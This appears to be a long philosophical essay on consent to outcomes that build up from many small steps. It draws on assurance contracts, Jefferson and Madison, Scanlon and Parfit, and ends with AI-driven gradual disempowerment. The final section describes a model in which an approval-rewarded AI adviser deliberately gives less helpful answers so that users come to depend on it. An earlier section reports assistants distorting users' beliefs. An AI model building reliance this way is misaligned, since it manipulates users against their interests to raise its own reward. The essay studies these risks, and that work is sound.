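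Suppose Ithaca's households could each pledge $25 under a contract that takes effect at 3,600 signatures, raising exactly $90,000. A household that signs can't waste its money on a train that closes anyway. But if the contract takes effect, each signer gains $5, while each of the 400 households that didn't sign gains $30. Every household would rather be one of the 400, so the contract may fail even though they all want the train.

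The organiser could instead require all 4,000 households to sign, at $22.50 each. Nobody could then benefit without paying, but one family away for the summer could block the plan. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying people who sign if the contract fails. Suppose the payment is $1. If all the others sign, a household gains $7.50 by signing and nothing by refusing. If anyone else refuses, it gains $1 by signing. Signing is better either way, so everyone signs and the organiser never pays the $1. This depends on every household valuing the train at more than $22.50. If one doesn't and refuses, the organiser owes the other 3,999 households $1 each and the town still has no train.

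Governments make conditional promises too. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Such a threshold protects countries from having to act alone, but it can also make one country's consent essential. After the United States, with about 36% of those emissions, declined to join, the treaty could not reach its threshold without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

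People can also make their consent conditional on a total. The blood donor could have done this, but the clinics would then have needed a shared register to comply.

A traveller in Ithaca would have had more trouble. She might have wanted to tell the bus company that she would ride with it only while the railroad had enough passengers to survive. The bus company had no reason to care, and by the time she learned the railroad's figures for the year, she had already taken her trips. Her condition would have mattered only if thousands of other travellers had adopted it, which would have required an assurance contract.

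### Deciding by vote

A vote does not need everyone's signature, so it can override the holdouts. Suppose 2,400 of the 4,000 households value the train at $50 a year and the other 1,600 don't value it. An annual levy of $22.50 per household would pass easily. The households that value the train would each be $27.50 a year better off, and the others would together pay $36,000 a year for a train they don't want.

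The town could instead charge only the 2,400 households that want the train. Each would pay $37.50 and still be $12.50 ahead, and nobody else would have a reason to object. Buchanan and Tullock point out that unanimity and full compensation amount to the same test. If a change produces enough gain to compensate everyone who loses by it, everyone could agree to it, leaving aside the difficulty of bargaining. But a household that wants the train can avoid the charge by claiming it doesn't.

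Ward argues in *Ballots as Signatures* that whether the 1,600 consented to the levy by taking part in the vote depends on what casting a ballot means in their society. Sometimes a vote signals that the voter accepts the result, but people can also vote for practical reasons while wanting to withhold their consent. On Ward's account, they avoid consenting only if they can make clear to others that they are withholding it. Someone who votes only to protect her $22.50 cannot indicate this on the ballot.

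A vote can also go against the people with the most to lose. If most households had cars and voted down the levy, those without cars would lose their only way out of town in a snowstorm. The Maple Leaf's passengers from Toronto could not have voted in Ithaca.

The best-known legal model of collective consent is the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, calls for it for measures such as relocation and large projects on their land. A people gives or withholds this consent as a group, through its own institutions, before the government approves the plan. But the declaration is not a treaty, and its standard for most projects is that states consult "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments take this to mean that they must seek consent but may go ahead if the people refuse.

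It can also be unclear who speaks for the group. When a company planned the Coastal GasLink pipeline across northern British Columbia, the elected councils of the First Nations along the route signed agreements with it. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, whose territory the pipeline crosses, said the decision belonged to them and refused consent, but the company built it.

When people are asked about each project separately, they again can't judge what the projects will add up to. In 2021 a judge in British Columbia ruled that the province had breached its treaty obligations to the Blueberry River First Nations. Over decades, officials had approved so many wells, roads and logging areas that members could no longer meaningfully hunt, fish and trap as the treaty promised. No single approval had caused this, and the province had no adequate way to account for their combined effect. In 2023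 the two sides agreed to limits on further disturbance of the land. The case concerned treaty rights, not consent as such, but the limits address the same difficulty because they apply to the total.

### Public agreement before superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for a form of collective consent to an outcome that does not yet exist. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want governments to prohibit developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the systems under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

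The signatories disagree about much else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the model of the data market, also signed. By April 2026 the statement had more than 133,000 signatures, according to *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026).

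The institute also polled Americans and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show this, since someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first. It is better evidence that most Americans would accept the statement's scientific condition.

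The other condition is much vaguer. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how to measure its agreement, or how much would be enough. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, a decision that could make people lose everything should require nearly unanimous agreement. Rost notes that some researchers do ask for the explicit consent of humanity as a whole. But requiring near unanimity would let a small minority veto the decision, and people who hoped superintelligence would cure their disease could complain that they had never consented to wait.

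Some critics think the conditions amount to a permanent ban. A reader who commented on Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* cites nuclear power, which many people have opposed for decades despite scientific consensus on its safety. Russell replied to this sort of worry by saying that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the scientific condition, but a technology could pass every safety test and still lack public support.

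Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised other objections in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate. A law would have to define superintelligence, and Ball expects any workable definition to cover systems that most people would want, such as one that solves the open problems in mathematics and speeds up AI research. He thinks a government would in practice allow the next generation of models and then forbid the one after it because it seemed too frightening. He also argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Only a specially licensed group could then do that work, which he argues would give the group a dangerous monopoly.

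Tegmark answered that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. A regulator could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies to show that a new system is unlikely to cause them, as drug companies must do for a new medicine. Ball replied that established industries would use such a regulator to stop changes that threatened them, for instance by adding job losses to the list.

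Tegmark's regulator would help with the problem of small steps, because each new model would have to pass a test that refers to the outcome. But passing the test would not show whether the public agreed. Public agreement would also be hard to interpret, as Ball's last point shows. A typist who votes against a system because it will take her job has a real interest in the result, but she isn't expressing a view about whether humans can control the system.

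Zvi, a blogger who signed the statement, defends it as a way to create common knowledge: opponents of superintelligence can see how many others share their view, and know that the others can see it too. On this view, people can agree on the aim first and work out the policy later. Like an assurance contract, a list of signatures shows people how many others support the aim, but the signers haven't promised to do anything once enough people have signed.

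Ball also doubted that governments would cooperate on a ban. In September 2026, Aguirre (2026) reported in *Statement* that 22 countries had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. A prohibition would need the agreement of every country able to build superintelligence, so any one of them could block it, as Russia could have blocked the Kyoto Protocol.

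### Laws that expire

A vote on superintelligence, or on a railway, would leave out everyone too young to take part. Thomas Jefferson thought the living had no right to bind such people for long. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no power over it, so every constitution, law and public debt should lapse when the generation that agreed to it has gone.

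To find out when that was, Jefferson used a French table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society in which that many people were born each year and died at those ages would have 348,417 members over the age of 21. Half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he wrote, anyone who enforced the law was using force and had no right to do so. (If everyone lived to 80, the same method would give about 30 years.)

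Jefferson considered the objection that later generations could repeal any law they disliked, and replied that repeal was not as good as automatic expiry. The people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, their representatives are sometimes corrupt, and factions can block a change that most people want. If a law lapses automatically, its supporters have to find a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents having to find one to end it.

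Madison thought this would be dangerous. He replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the same obstacles could stop people from renewing good laws in time. Most property rights depend on such laws, so property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would fight over who should own what afterwards. A country might even be left without a government. He added that the living owe something for improvements the dead left them, and that a debt incurred to repel an invader may benefit people for much longer than 19 years.

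He also saw that Jefferson's rule would not secure everyone's consent even within the 19 years. In the society Jefferson described, 18,675 people turn 21 each year, so a day after a vote, about 51 new adults are living under a law they had no part in. Madison argued that majority rule itself rests on an earlier agreement by everyone to accept it. If newcomers have to agree expressly, a society must either ask each of them to accept majority rule or pass every law again, unanimously, whenever someone comes of age. Madison saw no way to avoid this except to say that people tacitly assent to established laws when they don't openly object.

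David Hume had already attacked this idea in the essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave his country, so his staying doesn't show that he has agreed to its government. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea.

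Silence can amount to consent when objecting is easy. In an example Ward takes from A. John Simmons, the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone minds moving next week's session from Thursday to Tuesday, and people who say nothing have agreed to the change. An Ithaca resident without a car who stayed in town after February 1961 did not accept the closing by staying. Leaving in protest would have meant giving up her home and perhaps her job, and it would not have brought the trains back.

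Legislators now apply Jefferson's idea to particular laws through sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless they renew it. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not extend it. But Congress also set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A deadline guarantees legislators an occasion to reconsider a law, but by then many of them will have grown used to it.

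The right to withdraw consent is little use once the alternative has gone. When a law expires, the previous law usually applies again, but a railway doesn't reopen when the permission to close it runs out. Renewal could have helped Ithaca only while somebody kept the train available. Suppose the railroad had stopped the service for two years but kept the track and carriages in working order, at a cost of $20,000 a year, or $5 per household. Residents, including students who had arrived since the service stopped, could then have voted on the $22.50 levy after two winters without a train.

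## Hypothetical consent and principles no one could reasonably reject

Ithaca never held such a vote, and for many cumulative outcomes nobody could hold one. Usually no one proposes the outcome, some of the people it will affect are not yet born, and requiring unanimous agreement encourages people to hold out. Philosophers who still want to judge the outcome by agreement ask what people would accept, or what they could reasonably reject.

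Doctors reason this way about unconscious patients. Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) opens with such a patient, who needs a blood transfusion. Her near-certain agreement, if she could be asked, seems to help make the transfusion permissible. Some philosophers have similarly defended the state's authority by arguing that people would have consented to it if they had been rational.

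The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch likens relying on one to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water in other circumstances. The objection looks decisive if an imagined agreement is supposed to bind people as a real one would, but the philosopher T. M. Scanlon doesn't use the idea of agreement to bind anyone.

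### Judging the rule instead of the step

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a person who would bear a burden under a principle has a reason to reject it, but can't reasonably do so if every alternative would put a heavier burden on someone else. Unlike the choosers in Rawls's thought experiment, she knows her own place in society. She considers other people because she wants to be able to justify herself to them.

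Contractualism applies the test of reasonable rejection to principles rather than single acts, partly because small effects add up. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, quotes Parfit's remark that one act of pollution may shorten other people's lives by less than a minute. Many such acts can take years from the same person. She has little objection to any one of them, but a strong objection to a principle that permits them all.

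The ten firms that dropped their inspections show the difference this makes. A firm that drops its inspection gains 2 and leaves each of the others 1 worse off. If we compare individual complaints about that single step, the firm that would have to give up 2 has the strongest. But if we compare principles, each firm ends up 7 worse off when every firm may drop the inspection than when every firm must keep it. Any firm can therefore reject the permissive principle, and none has an objection of that size to the stricter one.

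Outsiders can object too, although they sign nothing. The firms' customers can object that goods are less safe. In the bakers' price war, people who couldn't afford bread before it began could reasonably reject a principle that kept the price up.

Basu also moved from acts to rules, but he relied on the Pareto principle, which can't rank two rules when people disagree about them. Suppose one of the ten firms has customers who will trust it whatever happens. If every firm drops the inspection, this firm gains 3 while the other nine still lose 7 each. Requiring inspections is then no longer better for everyone. Scanlon can still compare this firm's 3 with another firm's 7 and conclude that the first firm can't reasonably object to the requirement.

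Applying a principle repeatedly can also weaken a complaint. Parfit imagined a case in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many. White seems to have a strong objection to a principle that lets Grey keep the organ. Scanlon replies that if organs always went to whoever would gain most from them, White would have to give this one up as soon as someone else stood to gain more from it.

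A good rule doesn't settle what a firm should do when nobody follows it, and Scanlon now thinks he gave this problem too little attention. It is wrong for a firm to drop its inspections while the others keep theirs to protect the trade, because it breaks an established practice that they all need. Once nine firms have stopped, there is no practice left to break, but Scanlon thinks the tenth should do more than quietly keep paying for inspections. It should make some effort to get a rule established, for instance by saying publicly that the trade needs one and that it would comply.

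The travellers of Ithaca could easily reject a principle that required them to take a slow train on a fine day. A principle that allowed them to ignore every attempt to organise a levy is harder to defend, at least if the levy would have left each household better off. So perhaps no traveller did anything wrong by taking the bus, and any fault lay in failing to help set up another way of paying for the trains.

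Scanlon also counts the objections of people who don't yet exist, but this raises a problem when the steps affect who will exist. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, a 2016 talk, Parfit supposes that a community chooses an energy policy that is slightly better for its present members but makes life much worse a century later. The people who live with the bad results would not have been born under the other policy, so if their lives are worth living, they can't say that the choice made them worse off. Parfit concludes that Scanlon should let people reject a principle because it makes things go worse, not only because of what it does to them.

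### Half a million minutes

In his 1998 book, Scanlon held that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. His example is Jones, who has an accident in a television station's transmitter room during a football match. The station can spare Jones an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast. No viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's, so the station should interrupt the broadcast, however many people are watching.

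That seems right about Jones, but Parfit found a difficulty. *Justifiability to each person* (2003) examines the claim that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than any number of others one more minute each. No one who loses a minute loses nearly as much as someone who loses a year. Suppose that a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member.

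| What the community always chooses | Each person gets from her own turn | Each person gets from the others' turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 525,600 minutes | 0 | 1 year |
| The minutes | 0 | about 1,000,000 minutes | about 1.9 years |

If the community always helps the person with the strongest complaint, everyone loses almost a year of life.

This is a problem for any theory that compares complaints one person at a time. Like consent to single steps, this method permits every choice but leads to an outcome that everyone would refuse, because each comparison leaves out a million lost minutes.

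Scanlon can reply by comparing the two policies. Someone living under the first gets about 474,000 fewer minutes than she would under the second. She loses all those minutes herself, so she can reject the first policy on her own behalf, without adding up different people's complaints. This is a good answer for the community of a million, and it is the same answer as for the ten firms.

It is less clear what to do if the choice comes up only once. One could argue that each act in the series has the same effects whether or not anyone repeats it, so an act that is wrong in the series is also wrong alone. This argument fails when the acts interact. For example, one dose of a painkiller can help a patient whom fifty doses would kill. But the years and minutes don't interact in this way.

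A defender of Scanlon's old view could answer that the two cases differ in who ends up with what. In the series, a person who gives up her year gets about a million minutes back from the others' turns. If the choice comes up only once, she gets nothing back, so she has a complaint that nobody in the series has. This reply is fair, but it requires whoever makes the choice to know how often it will recur, and people usually don't know this when small steps stretch over decades.

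Parfit also gave a case that involves no repetition. Jack and a million other people will all die at 30 unless doctors help them. The doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35. Jack stands to gain the most, so on a strict comparison between individuals, the doctors should give him the 40 years. Parfit thought this clearly false, and would have given everyone the five years even if there were only about seven other people. In his view, each of these people should be able to object on behalf of the whole group. He thought utilitarians were wrong to ignore how badly off people are, but not wrong to count how many are affected. He did find it fairly plausible, though, that the doctors should help Jack rather than give five more years to each of twenty people who would live to 70 anyway.

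Scanlon has since abandoned the strict comparison. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger on one rock or several on another. If the lone stranger wants to reject a principle of saving the larger group, he has to consider what each of them would lose as a result. Their reasons add up for him, much as a father has more reason to go home early if both his wife and his daughter want him there. One of their reasons balances his own, and the others are enough to decide in favor of saving the larger group.

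Scanlon adds up reasons only when they are relevant to the decision. The viewers' enjoyment is relevant when the station schedules maintenance, but not when it decides whether to relieve Jones's severe pain. Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance, or of when many small burdens outweigh a large one. If he held that a minute is never relevant against a year, his view would again give the wrong result about the million choices. To avoid this, he would have to let relevance depend on how often people will apply the principle.

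Other philosophers let smaller claims add up only when they are serious enough compared with the larger ones. On some of these views, two groups can each lose when a rescuer compares them separately with their opposing groups, but win when the rescuer compares both groups together with both opposing groups. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* calls this result unavoidable but not devastating. If the result is unavoidable, moral verdicts on separate choices, like consents to separate steps, need not hold for the choices taken together.

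### When a refusal doesn't count

Suppose a household in Ithaca has no reasonable objection to a levy but refuses to accept it anyway. Someone who thinks authority requires actual consent will say the household owes nothing. Estlund, in *Normative Consent and Authority*, points out that this view treats consent and refusal differently, because it allows that duress can void consent but treats every refusal as valid, however bad the reason for it.

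Estlund suggests that a refusal to consent to authority can be void too, if it is wrong to refuse. By authority he means the moral power to require people to act by telling them to. A person whose refusal would be void is under the authority just as if she had consented. Estlund calls this normative consent. It doesn't depend on anyone having asked her, because her answer would have made no difference.

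Suppose the town council had asked for authority to set the levy, and a household that wanted the trains had held out for nearly $30,000. If holding out was wrong, Estlund could say that the household still owed its $22.50. A household with no use for the trains might have refused without doing anything wrong, and its refusal would then stand. So Estlund's theory can override a holdout without overriding everyone who refuses, but only if we already know which refusals are wrong.

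Some refusals of consent are binding even when they are wrongful. In Estlund's example, a dog has settled in a neighbour's yard, and the neighbour refuses to let its owner in, purely to frustrate him. If the dog is safe and will soon come out, the owner may still have to stay outside. If someone withdraws consent to sex merely to anger a partner, the partner must still stop. Estlund suspects that people have a weightier interest in keeping others away from their bodies and property than in avoiding duties to obey, but he says he has not yet explained which wrongful refusals are binding. Even if the household has a duty to pay, that does not settle whether the council may take the money by force.

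### What an imagined yes can replace

If Simmons is right that appeals to imagined agreement are mostly arguments that an arrangement is good, the agreement itself seems to add nothing to the argument. Estlund answers objections of this kind by arguing that a requirement to consent can be part of the explanation even though there are further reasons for that requirement.

Enoch replies with a comparison from chemistry. A substance's solubility can explain what it does in the body even though solubility depends on physical structure, because several different structures could make it soluble. Similarly, the unconscious patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, only that she would have agreed. Enoch thinks this reply may work less well when we ask what people would accept if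 they were rational, since that may already be asking how good their reasons are.

Enoch asks why actual consent matters in order to find out when hypothetical consent can replace it. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion, one because of her religion and the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but he finds treating the woman more troubling because her refusal comes from a commitment central to her life. Asking what she would have said helps protect her from treatment that goes against that commitment. Enoch calls this concern nonalienation.

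Consent also protects what Enoch calls sovereignty, a person's right to have the last word. If he asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter withholds it for the sake of his health, she cannot defend this by pointing out that he would have decided differently in other circumstances, because the decision was his and he had already made it.

Enoch is confident that sovereignty matters a great deal in politics. A dictator who respected everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator. Enoch therefore calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless". By the same reasoning, nobody can defend closing a railway merely by saying that the townspeople would have agreed, since somebody could have asked them.

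The objection is weaker against a critic who says that people would have refused an outcome. If the outcome destroys something at the centre of their lives, they have a complaint about alienation even if nobody asked them. Members of the Blueberry River First Nations, who could no longer hunt and fish as their treaty had promised, may have had such a complaint. Most people in Ithaca probably didn't feel that a slow train was so central to their lives.

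Scanlon can accept Dworkin's objection entirely, because he doesn't claim that anyone has agreed to anything. He somewhat regrets calling his theory contractualism, since the name suggests an actual or hypothetical agreement when he means only the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. He uses the value of having a choice to explain why promises must be voluntary, without giving consent any independent moral significance. His test can be applied to a cumulative outcome, but his theory is about what people can justify to each other, not about consent.

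Estlund still counts his view as a hypothetical consent theory, but he describes its distinctive part as "anti-voluntarist" because it denies effect to some of people's choices. Enoch's account stays closer to consent, since the doctor has to find out what this patient cares about. His account is also the hardest to extend to a whole town, because residents care about different things.

A firm that wants the inspections back can truthfully tell its nine competitors that none of them could reasonably reject a rule requiring inspections, even though none of them ever agreed to one.

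## Gradual disempowerment as a test of consent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation much as Ithaca lost its trains. In its scenario, people and institutions keep giving work and decisions to AI because it handles them better or more cheaply, until humans can no longer change where their societies are heading. The scenario doesn't require AI systems to rebel or deceive anyone.

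### The argument claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems working in their favour partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
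3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

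The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they earn money too. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Harmful beliefs are limited in a similar way, since a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community.

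A sceptic can point out that labour kept its 60% share while machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI may outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including those they would move into. The argument would be much weaker if people kept doing some large and indispensable part of the work.

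Kulveit and colleagues present a simple illustrative model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Workers who judged each step by its effect on their pay would have good reason to welcome the early steps.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state might restrain firms, or public opinion might restrain the state, can also do damage. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

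### A firm, a user and a government

Suppose an insurance company employs 200 people to assess claims. An AI system can do the work for a tenth of the cost, so the company buys it. The company could probably dismiss the staff, but it offers each of them enough money that they all leave gladly. Everyone who took part has agreed and gained.

Outsiders bear the other effects. Workers elsewhere lose some bargaining power, because a strike is less of a threat once one firm has shown how to manage without staff. Rival insurers now have higher costs than this one, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. By the time the tenth insurer decides whether to automate, nine others have cut their prices. Like the firms that dropped their inspections, it is comparing automation with a position that has already worsened. Students who see this happening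 stop training as assessors, and after some years a company that wanted to return to human assessors couldn't find them.

As in the bakers' price war, customers benefit, and hardly anyone thinks that workers in other trades had a right to keep those 200 people in their jobs. The objection has to be about the combined effect of thousands of such decisions.

A user who follows advice seems to affect fewer people. A woman asks an AI system how to reply to a difficult message from her sister, likes the suggestion and sends it. She has consented, and the help may well be good. But if she does this for years, she may lose the habit of working out what she wants to say, and may stop minding the loss. This case violates the assumption that her preferences stay the same.

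Good advice can also harm people when everyone takes it from the same source. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, discuss this risk, called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose ten employers each independently make the mistake of rejecting a good applicant 20% of the time. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they all switch to the same AI system, which makes this mistake only 10% of the time, each employer decides better, but the applicant now has a one in ten chance of being rejected by all ten. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that this uniformity isn't inevitable, since people may use different systems, ask different questions or ignore the answers. They also say that most studies so far measure people's intentions or self-reported use of AI, not whether people rely on it in important decisions.

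A government can stop depending on its citizens as a result of trying to help them. Suppose automation has cut wages, and voters approve a tax on AI profits that pays every adult $20,000 a year. The majority has consented, and the payments may be the fairest response available. But citizens now depend on the state for their income, and the state depends on AI companies for its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing an economic problem this way shifts the burden onto politics. Voters may be mistaken about how the tax will affect their power, and their children will live with the result without having voted on it.

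Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. It also kept taxing its citizens, however. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi otherwise agrees with the argument but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's complaint about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Zvi thinks ordinary people's power rests more on their ability to strike, rebel or stop doing the work. If so, taxation matters less than the automation of jobs, police forces and armies, and the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with oil states.

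Rawls held that institutions should correct the unfair outcomes that separate fair agreements can add up to. In gradual disempowerment, those institutions are losing their incentives to protect the people who need that correction.

### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they keep or increase their wealth but lose their share of influence. The numbers below are invented, with prices held constant.

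| | Total output | Output that people direct | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Later | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Later still | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |

People end up directing ten times as many resources as before, but their share of the total falls to a tenth of what it was. AI systems decide what to do with the rest, perhaps building computers for purposes that no person cares about or understands.

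If everyone's income rises at every step and people care only about income, the earlier proof shows that everyone ends up better off, so it isn't obvious what anyone could object to.

One possible complaint is that people also care about having a say. If so, each step took away something they valued, perhaps too little to notice, and none of the steps was a Pareto improvement. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that even if life gets no worse than it is now, humanity will have lost an enormous amount of potential, because it can no longer direct resources towards the ends it chooses. They compare the outcome with what people could have had, whereas the proof compares it only with where people started.

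Even people who care only about income have a reason to want influence, because they may need it to protect that income. Suppose that each of 50 steps adds $1,000 a year to everyone's income, but also adds a 0.1% yearly chance that the income will stop for good. Someone who earns $50,000 and thinks only about the coming year will consider any one of these steps a good deal. After all 50, she gets $100,000 a year with a 5% yearly chance of losing it permanently. Over 60 years she can expect about $1.9 million, compared with $3 million if she had refused every step. Even the first step alone costs her about $29,000 in expected income over those 60 years, so she was mistaken in thinking it would leave her better off.

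Relative disempowerment can also become absolute. If land goes to whoever will pay most, people who direct 9% of the spending may be unable to keep the land they need, no matter how cheap other goods have become.

Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's possible future to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. The comparison helps readers picture the result, but those peoples lost most of their power through conquest and broken treaties, not through a series of exchanges they welcomed.

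It also matters what people would have lost control of. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It notes that people can have control at one level and lack it at another, and can lose it without any AI system gaining it. By this definition, someone in the richer society might fully control her career and her holidays but have no effect on the laws she lives under. Chin and colleagues also report that the philosopher Sven Nyholm doubts more control is always better, since self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't. This is a fair warning against treating every loss of human influence as a harm, but it applies less when people lose the ability to govern themselves.

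### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best direct evidence about people handing decisions to AI is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a given situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. They can't usually see a user's values in a transcript, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause any of these. One version of Claude removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate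 or severe. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

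Some users had clearly acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote, then expressed regret with remarks like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

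Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, though these ratings come only from users who chose to give feedback. If approval counts as consent, people consented more readily to conversations that put their judgment at risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may conflict with long-term interests, but also that people may have a lasting desire to defer.

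In the same feedback data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, but the people giving feedback, or how much they trusted AI, may have changed too.

This is evidence about the user's hand-over, but only weak evidence about the larger scenario. Each rating covers one conversation, so it can't show whether someone has come to depend on advice over a year. A person can also see her situation accurately and act on her own values, yet have no power to change her society. Sharma and colleagues suggest one link between the hand-over and the larger scenario. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have stopped applying their own values, much important work will no longer reflect anyone's values.

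### An adviser that gains from being relied on

Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow a relationship over time, but Oberman (2026) models one in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. In Oberman's example, a driver at first checks an assistant's directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking. A year later she can't reconstruct the route on her own.

Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

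new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how much the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser, an AI system rewarded for approval, can either give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that makes the user more dependent. Oberman assumes that users who rely on the adviser more second-guess it less and rate it higher.

In the worked example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers approval by 0.1. Sent to a user who doesn't yet rely on the adviser, it raises *ε* by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a fifteen-round conversation, sending such a message at the start recovers only 0.097 of approval, so the adviser does best by giving only helpful answers. In a sixteen-round conversation, the message recovers 0.102,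 so the adviser increases its total approval by sending it.

The adviser's best policy therefore depends on how long the relationship lasts, even if nothing about the adviser or the user changes. Over sixteen rounds, the best policy is to send one such message, after which the user follows the advice 1% of the time. If the relationship has no end, the best policy with the same numbers is to send 64 in a row, and she ends up following the advice about 47% of the time.

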